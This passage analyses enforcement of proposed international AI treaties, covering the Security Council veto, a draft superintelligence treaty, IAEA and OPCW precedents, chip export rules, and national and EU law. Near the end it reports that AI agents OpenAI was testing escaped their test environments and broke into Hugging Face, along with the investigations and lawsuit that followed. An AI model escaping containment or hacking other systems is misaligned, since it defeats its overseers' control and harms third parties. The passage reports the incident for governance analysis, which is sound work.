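The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 is no more explicit about enforcement than the 2023 proposals, though another later draft is. It improves on many of the 2023 proposals by specifying who would judge a model's risk, but "states parties will bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions". An international institution might carry out inspections, mainly to reduce suspicion between governments. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives. Their recommendations give the Council no role, much like those of the 2023 papers that left enforcement to states.

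The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building superintelligence by anything like current methods would kill everyone. It came with a draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the treaty as an illustration, but it has the most detailed noncompliance procedure of any of these texts.

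The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. Like the Security Council, it would have the five permanent members and ten states elected for two-year terms, but no member would have a veto. Each member would have one vote, and most decisions would need a simple majority, so if everyone voted, a permanent member accused of cheating would need seven others on its side to defeat a motion. A boycott would be slightly easier to organise, since the quorum is two-thirds, or ten members, and six could prevent a meeting by staying away.

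Under the treaty, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If a majority of the Executive Council approves a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, the state must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the treaty calls Protective Actions.

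Protective Actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member state may take them without a prior vote, on "credible evidence" that someone inside or outside the treaty is trying to build superintelligence in breach of its rules. The Executive Council reviews whether each action is necessary and proportionate, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions. The evidence is much easier to find because the treaty assumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence.

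Except in emergencies, a state should try other approaches before reaching this point, such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an "appeal to the UN Security Council for action". If a veto blocks the appeal, or if time is short, the treaty lets the state proceed anyway.

The legal basis for acting without the Security Council is doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the speed of the threat may justify acting pre-emptively. But Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may strike before an attack, and they usually argue about troop movements and missile launches, which are very different from training a model. The Charter prevails over conflicting treaties, so the parties could not make an attack on a non-party lawful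 merely by agreeing that it was. Article 51 also requires a state to report its self-defence to the Council immediately, so the matter would still come before it.

The proposal by MIRI, a research institute, for a coalition led by the United States and China includes a draft agreement in an appendix. MIRI expects the halt to superintelligence to last until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. In that time, the governments of both countries would change repeatedly, as would the Security Council's elected members, so an enforcement plan that depends on how votes line up today would be poorly suited to such a long halt.

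Enforcement clauses have become more explicit in some drafts without giving the Council a larger role. The 2023 compute-cap treaty refers suspected violations to the Council and specifies no further steps. The 2025 draft includes a full range of penalties and is designed to work even if the Council does nothing.

### The case for referral

The best reason to involve the Council is that its orders under Chapter VII bind every UN member. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and an AI treaty might start with very few. The compute-cap treaty would enter into force after two ratifications. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a UN report that looked at some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that seven wealthy countries were party to all of them and more than a hundred countries to none. A company could move its training run to one of those hundred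 countries without breaking any agreement. If the Council banned the supply of chips to the project, that country and all its suppliers would have to obey.

A Council order would also override a government's other commitments, because obligations under the UN Charter take precedence. A country that supplies chips could not cite a trade agreement with the violator as a reason to keep supplying them.

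Using the Security Council would avoid the need for a new enforcement body, because the Council already has members, voting rules and long practice in running sanctions. It can restrict trade with a whole country, and it can also freeze the assets of named companies and individuals, which is useful for AI because the violator may well be a company. Chesterman argues that AI is moving economic and increasingly political power from governments to companies, and penalties that reach only governments would become less effective as this continued.

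Referral would also allow the Council to treat a violation as a threat to the peace. State A would probably describe an unreported training run as a domestic matter, or at most a technical breach. The Charter generally keeps the UN out of domestic matters, but it makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, so State A could not rely on that defence once the Council had found a threat to the peace. An AI treaty could help by stating the danger in advance. Miotti's preamble calls for measures "to safeguard international peace and security", which is the Charter's language. The Council would not have to agree, but any member that had signed the treaty would find it awkward to argue that dangerous AI was outside the Council's responsibilities.

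The Council's interest in AI has mostly been in how people use it in conflicts. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security on 31 December 2025. France was the only permanent member among them. The Council held an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September 2026, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, which lists algorithmic targeting, disinformation, cyber operations and sanctions evasion among the new risks. Treating a training run as a threat to the peace, before anyone had used the model, would go considerably further than these discussions.

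Perhaps the most persuasive argument for involving the Security Council is that some governments will consider attacking a data centre if they believe its model could kill everyone, whether or not a treaty mentions attacks. A Council resolution would give an attack clear legal authority, and the debate beforehand would give the accused state a last chance to admit inspectors. Under the Protective Actions in the 2025 draft, by contrast, a single government could judge the evidence and attack, and the review would come afterwards.

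None of this helps if the Council cannot agree, so referral is most promising against a country without powerful friends.

### Where a veto would stop the test case

In version two of the test case, State A is not a permanent member of the Security Council. Under the compute-cap treaty, any other party that suspected the company of building a highly dangerous system would have to report its suspicion to the Council, and could do so on the day it saw the electricity records. Nindler's agency could bring the same case with an inspector's account of the refusal. The Council could then order State A to open the data centre and forbid all UN members to sell it chips. State A could not veto these measures, but a close ally among the five permanent members could.

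In version one, State A is a permanent member of the Security Council. It could not keep the matter out of the Council entirely, because the veto applies only to some votes.

| Step in the Council | Could State A veto it? |
|---|---|
| Putting the matter on the agenda | No, this is a procedural vote |
| Recommending a settlement under Chapter VI | No, if State A is a party to the dispute, because it must abstain |
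| Finding a threat to the peace under Chapter VII | Yes |
| Ordering sanctions | Yes |
| Authorising force | Yes |

The process would therefore stop when the Council had to decide whether the training run was a threat to the peace. Until then, the other members could make State A defend itself in public and recommend that it admit inspectors. Since 2022, the General Assembly has also had a standing arrangement to debate any veto within ten working days. State A could ignore both the recommendation and the debate. The Council could not authorize the Chapter VII force Nindler described or impose a penalty after a report under the compute-cap treaty. The kind of agency The Elders wanted would face the same obstacle if its treaty had copied Article XII.C.

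Under the 2025 draft, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an eight-member majority of the Executive Council could order an inspection of a data centre in any country. The accused state could not veto the inspection, but it could delay it by objecting to the inspectors, since both it and its accuser must approve the team. If it still refused access, the same majority could find a violation, call for sanctions and recommend Protective Actions.

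In version two, those steps might well work, because State A would face sanctions from the treaty's members and a credible threat to its data centre. In version one, the majority could recommend a strike on American or Chinese territory, but some government would have to carry it out and expect retaliation, whatever State A had promised when it signed. State A could also give notice that it was leaving the treaty, but withdrawal would take 12 months, during which it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it kept them, the treaty would still authorise Protective Actions against it after it left.

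## The points on which the proposals part, and the evidence on each

Much of the disagreement between the 2023 proposals is about how governments would behave. The compute-cap treaty would send suspected violations to the Security Council, Trager and colleagues expected trade restrictions to work faster, and OpenAI's founders left penalties to be decided later. The history of arms inspections, research on older treaties and a break-in by AI agents in July 2026 provide some evidence on each of these choices.

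### Whether referral leads to enforcement

The table covers four of the six states that the IAEA's Board had reported to the Security Council since 1991. The others were Iraq, which had just lost a war, and Romania, whose new government had itself revealed its predecessor's violation.

| State | When the Board reported it | What the Council did | Attacks on its nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 and February 2003 | Asked it to reconsider in May 1993; imposed sanctions in October 2006 | None |
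| Libya | March 2004 | Welcomed its decision to disarm | None |
| Syria | June 2011 | Took no action | September 2007 |
| Iran | February 2006 and September 2026 | Imposed sanctions from December 2006; held a meeting in October 2026 | June 2025, and again from February 2026 |

North Korea's case began much like the test case. Early in 1993, inspectors suspected that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to see two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported the country to the Council within weeks, but the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, and China abstained even on that. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. The Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested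 its first bomb. The IAEA had detected the problem early and reported it quickly, so nearly all of the thirteen-year delay came after the referral.

Libya was the easiest case because there was little left to enforce. After secret talks with the United States and Britain, its government announced in December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programme, and it was already dismantling the equipment when the Board reported Libya.

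Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, and its Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the UN Security Council. Russia and China opposed the report, and the Council did nothing. Syria had let inspectors visit the destroyed site in June 2008, but it did not agree to give them access to all the suspected sites until 2025, after a change of government.

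The case for referral therefore rests mostly on Iran between 2006 and 2015. The Council first ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, and when Iran did not, it passed a series of sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Lawfare, 2024), by Akash Wasil, who had helped draft the compute-cap treaty, credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Reaching the deal took nine years and the agreement of all five permanent members. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal, and the IAEA had no procedure for dealing with a permanent member that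 left.

#### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in noncompliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain since at least 2019. In a passage quoted by SpaceWar, the Board added that the agency's inability to give assurances about the programme raised questions "within the competence" of the Security Council, but it did not send the Council a report. That required a second resolution, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). Iran responded to the June finding by announcing a new enrichment plant. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States soon joined in.

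France, Germany and the United Kingdom brought back UN sanctions that September, using a clause in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal. The Board's finding did not trigger their return. Under the clause, any participant could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to perform its commitments, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. According to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, the negotiators designed this "snapback" so that no permanent member could veto it. According to the United Nations, the three governments invoked it in August, two attempts to continue the sanctions relief failed in September, and the sanctions applied again from 27 September.

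Snapback is probably the most useful part of the Iranian case for anyone drafting an AI treaty. Normally a permanent member can protect an ally by casting one vote against sanctions. Under this clause, Iran's allies needed nine votes in favour of continued relief, and France, Britain or the United States could have vetoed it. Trager and colleagues applied the same idea by making enforcement a condition of certification, so governments would have to act together to avoid imposing a penalty. But the Council could restore the sanctions on Iran only because it had agreed on them between 2006 and 2010. An AI treaty would need that agreement at the outset, and the United States and China would each have to accept a clause that the other could use against it.

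Snapback has also proved easier to trigger than to carry out. A permanent member that cannot stop the sanctions can still veto UN monitoring of compliance. Russia and China maintain that the 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions have no legal basis. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American draft that would have renewed the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Eleven members voted in favour, and Somalia and Pakistan abstained (Euronews, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026). The American delegation accused Russia and China of trying "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". In 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of a similar panel for North Korea.

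The veto came eight days after the Board finally reported Iran to the Council. The General Assembly met on 1 October to examine the veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but the Assembly could not reverse it. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that when the Council discussed the referral on 27 October, observers saw it as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

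The IAEA knows much less about Iran than it did before the bombing. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that in mid-November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and that in the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can confirm how much survived. Iran's ambassador says the strikes have made safe access "materially impossible", while the IAEA's Director General says there is no technical obstacle.

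Inspectors had also lost access because of diplomatic pressure. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that after the Board passed another critical resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume. An AI agency would face the same trade-off, because its inspectors could work in a country only with the government's permission, and an accusation would give the government a reason to withdraw it.

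#### Referral and military action

Trager and colleagues wrote that an IAEA referral sometimes results in "military action by member states". The four cases in the table offer little support for this claim. The Council did not authorise force over a nuclear violation in any of them. It authorised the bombing of Libya in 2011 to protect civilians in a civil war. Israel bombed the Syrian building almost four years before the Board reported Syria. The attack on Iran in June 2025 came nineteen years after the first referral and fifteen months before the second. It came a day after the Board's finding, but Israel must have planned such a large operation well before the vote.

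Iraq fits the remark better. The Board found it in noncompliance in July 1991, and inspectors then dismantled its nuclear weapons programme under ceasefire terms set by the Council. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, a finding that proved correct. Despite this, the United States and Britain invaded later that month. They relied on earlier Council resolutions about disarmament because they could not get a new one authorising the war.

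Trager and colleagues describe the IAEA's enforcement more accurately in a table comparing possible models for an AI agency. They mark it as ambiguous because the agency only refers violations to a Council that "potentially takes action". Governments have attacked nuclear sites with and without a referral when they judged it worthwhile, so a drafter who adds a referral clause to an AI treaty should not count on it to bring about or prevent the use of force.

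#### When the accused is a permanent member

The IAEA has never had to report a permanent member of the Security Council, so its record cannot show what would happen in version one of the test case. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison because it binds the permanent members too. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which, like the IAEA, depends on the Council for serious penalties. The OPCW has a stronger formal right of access than the IAEA, since a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another with about twelve hours' notice. But no government requested one in the convention's first quarter-century.

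Wasil describes two OPCW cases. In 2021 the organisation suspended some of Syria's membership rights for using chemical weapons, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked anything stricter. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had itself used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. The OPCW opened no official investigation of the allegation. The penalties Wasil reports are American sanctions and the loss of Russia's seat on the OPCW's governing council. However, Russia had failed to win re-election to the council some months before the American announcement, and it remained a member of the organisation.

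Syria's suspension shows that an agency can penalize a member without the Security Council. The penalty was mild for a government fighting a civil war, but Russia could not veto it because the members decided by vote. The Russian case is more discouraging because other governments had the right to demand an inspection, and none used it against a nuclear power. An AI agency with excellent access rules could fail in the same way if its members were afraid to accuse the United States or China.

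#### Whether detection is worth having by itself

Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued in June 2023 that the IAEA model had already failed. He wrote that if the alarming predictions about AI were correct and the world responded with an IAEA-style agency, "we're already doomed". His argument depends on the size of the danger. The nuclear system has survived North Korea's bomb because one more nuclear-armed state is dangerous but not fatal to everyone else. If a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, the IAEA's success rate would be inadequate, because one failure could be fatal. For smaller dangers, such as a company releasing a model that helps criminals, the same success rate might be quite good.

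Wasil accepts much of the criticism but thinks that inspections are valuable even when punishment fails. During the investigations of Iran in the 2000s, the IAEA regularly gave governments technical briefings, and most of them trusted it as a source. The briefings probably mattered a great deal in winning Russian and Chinese votes for sanctions, because both countries had little reason to accept American intelligence about Iran after the false claims about Iraq's weapons.

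Wasil also sets a lower standard for an AI agreement, arguing that compliance will come and go and that the agreement only needs to last long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced systems safely. That might take 10, 30 or 50 years. The nuclear record suggests that even 10 years may be hard to achieve. The American deal with North Korea held for about eight years, and the United States left the Iran deal little more than two years after it took effect.

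Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a similar argument during the bombing of Iran. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he observes that almost no one doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, but that this did not prevent a war. Brundage still supports an IAEA for AI, because governments agree about some dangers and could use an auditor to confirm that everyone was taking basic precautions. But he writes that such an agency "would not tell us what to do" about a country that refused to follow the rules.

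Brundage adds that detecting a violation might not leave enough time to respond. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that governments could act if they saw it moving toward one. An important change to an AI system, such as switching off a safety feature, might take hours or minutes, so even an accurate inspection report could come too late. Large training runs take much longer, which is one reason to concentrate inspections on them.

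The second Iranian referral is still before the Council, so this dispute is not quite settled. New sanctions on Iran would show that a referral can change the minds of permanent members who opposed it from the start. For now, the cases suggest only that referral leads to penalties when the permanent members already want them, and that inspectors can help persuade those who are undecided.

### Whether trade restrictions can restrain a leading AI power

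If the Council is unreliable, trade is the obvious substitute. Trager and colleagues supported their plan by citing *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), a review of 224 studies that measured what treaties achieved. It combined the results of the 82 studies with the strongest methods and found that most kinds of treaty had failed to produce the effects their drafters intended. The exception was treaties governing trade and finance, which consistently worked.

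Trager and colleagues summarise this by saying that agreements with "a trade component" are much more likely to succeed. That overstates the finding, because the exception was for treaties whose subject was trade or finance. Countries generally sign those treaties because they expect to gain from the trade itself, and they follow the rules to keep the gains. An AI treaty would restrict something its strongest members badly want to do, and use trade to punish them for doing it. The success of trade and finance treaties is therefore weak evidence that an AI treaty would succeed.

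The same review has a result more relevant to AI. For treaties on security, human rights, the environment and other subjects outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed any potential to make them more effective. This is some of the best evidence against the proposals that described inspections but no penalty. However, drafters may put strong penalties mainly into treaties that governments already intend to keep, in which case the penalties would deserve only part of the credit. The result is also an average across many countries, so it cannot show how a penalty would affect the most powerful one.

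Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties tended to work through social pressure and changing norms rather than slower legal processes. So even a treaty with penalties might owe much of its effect to governments' concern for their reputation.

#### The American chip rule of November 2026

The clearest current example of denying AI inputs to a leading power is American. Chinese developers could not freely import the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent them in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*

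The rule shows that one government can affect data centres in other countries and customers who never own a chip. An AI agency's members would need a similar rule, because a state that had lost its right to buy chips could otherwise rent them from a neighbour. Any other country would find the US rule hard to copy, since it works only because the United States controls the technology in the chips.

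The effect on China may be substantial. The Chinese AI developer Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres. The Business Times reported this, citing unnamed sources, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Moonshot would have reason to exaggerate the harm if it hopes to get the rule relaxed, or to play it down if it wants to reassure investors. Even if the estimate is accurate, Moonshot would keep its existing models and continue to train new ones, but more slowly.

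A delay of that size could be an effective penalty if China could end it by changing its behaviour, but the present rule does not allow that. The United States is enforcing its own policy towards a rival, and there is no international standard a Chinese company could meet to get the chips back. Like the older export controls, the rule would have to become conditional on compliance before it could enforce an AI agreement. Until then, it mainly gives China a reason to build its own chip industry.

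China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers worldwide need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, China and the United States had each agreed to suspend some of their newest restrictions for a year. The United States suspended a control it had adopted for national security, because keeping it had become too damaging. Members of an AI treaty would face the same pressure, and most are far more vulnerable to it than the United States.

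Using trade against the United States would be harder still. Brundage thinks AI hardware is easier to monitor than nuclear material because its supply chain depends on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make the most advanced chips and one Dutch company, ASML, to make the machines that produce them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle use this dependence to put pressure on American AI developers, but neither is likely to cut off American companies because an inspector has reported an undeclared training run. Taiwan relies on American help to deter a Chinese attack, and the Netherlands belongs to an alliance led by the United States.

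Trade restrictions can therefore slow a leading AI power that imports its chips, at least for a few years. There is no good evidence yet that they can make such a power follow a shared rule. A convincing test would need an agreed standard, a published judgment that a major power had broken it, and restrictions that ended when the power complied. The European Union may soon provide a smaller test, because it has begun using access to its market to regulate American AI companies.

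### Whether penalties can wait for an agency

OpenAI's founders thought the world would "eventually" need an international agency, and said nothing about penalties in the meantime. Going in stages makes practical sense. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment expected that binding conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and that progress would depend at first on nonbinding agreements and declarations of principle. If so, drafting penalties for a treaty nobody is ready to sign would be wasted effort.

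But the wait may be long. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to plan an international AI organisation at a global summit and agree on its structure within six months. The 28 governments at the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, commissioned a scientific report. Three years later, no international organisation certifies how countries regulate AI.

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). An IAEA for AI would have done roughly the same fact-finding, but METR is a private organisation with no power to penalise anyone, so penalties were left to governments.

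California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in. According to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court can decide whether a company was careless without waiting for an AI treaty, and it can make an American company obey the judgment.

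The European Commission, which enforces much of EU law, moved first but more quietly. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

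Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

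Those powers took effect a few weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The duties they enforce had applied to new general-purpose models for a year, but OpenAI's lawyers could still cite the delay in its defense. The Act's exemption for research may give them a better argument, since some lawyers think it covers this kind of testing. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, and the Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market. Several of the 2023 proposals have a similar gap. For example, an international authority that could only restrict deployment would have had little power over a model that its developer was still testing.

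No international AI agency could have responded, because none has the power to inspect or penalise a developer. The Security Council could have discussed the break-in, but only if its members treated an attack on one company by another company's software as a threat to international peace. The United States could also have vetoed any measure against OpenAI, which is an American company.

The European Commission comes closest to being an exception. It acts for 27 countries and can penalise a foreign company directly, much as Chowdhury wanted her global body to do. It can do this because its member states have passed a shared law that their courts will enforce, and because American companies want European customers. Governments could ignore the Commission, as could companies that did not sell in Europe.

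#### What the break-in can and cannot settle

Supporters of waiting can point out that existing authorities acted without an international agency and could impose heavier penalties than the IAEA ever could. This is a fair point about companies, since OpenAI has offices, assets and customers within reach of the authorities pursuing it, and both it and Hugging Face are based in the United States.

The incident was also an easy case in an important respect, because OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, calling the break-in a "warning shot", and no government refused to let anyone investigate. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company working closely with its government, California could still have sued, but it might have had no way to collect damages. The Commission could have closed the European market to the company's models, but that would matter only if the company was selling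 there. Nobody could have made China admit investigators. This is the situation in the test case, and national law cannot resolve it.

The responses also suggest that penalties need to be agreed in advance, even if an agency can be set up later. California and the Commission could act because legislators had created the necessary powers before they were needed, and the Commission's late start shows how awkward it is when powers arrive after the event. Snapback is a stronger example. In 2015 negotiators agreed what would happen if Iran broke its commitments, and ten years later three governments could use that clause even though the Council would never have agreed on a new one. The IAEA had no comparable power, despite almost seventy years of experience.

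It is too early to know whether the penalties will work. By early December 2026 the lawsuit was less than three weeks old, and the Commission had not fined anyone over the break-in. If penalties from the courts and the Commission lead developers to contain their agents better, it will be reasonable to leave companies to national and European law and keep an international agency for states. If the Commission's case fails because of the research exemption, or if Washington presses Europe to drop it, the proposals that wanted binding international powers over companies will look stronger. How to deal with a government that protects a violator is a harder question, and it will stay open until a government protects one.
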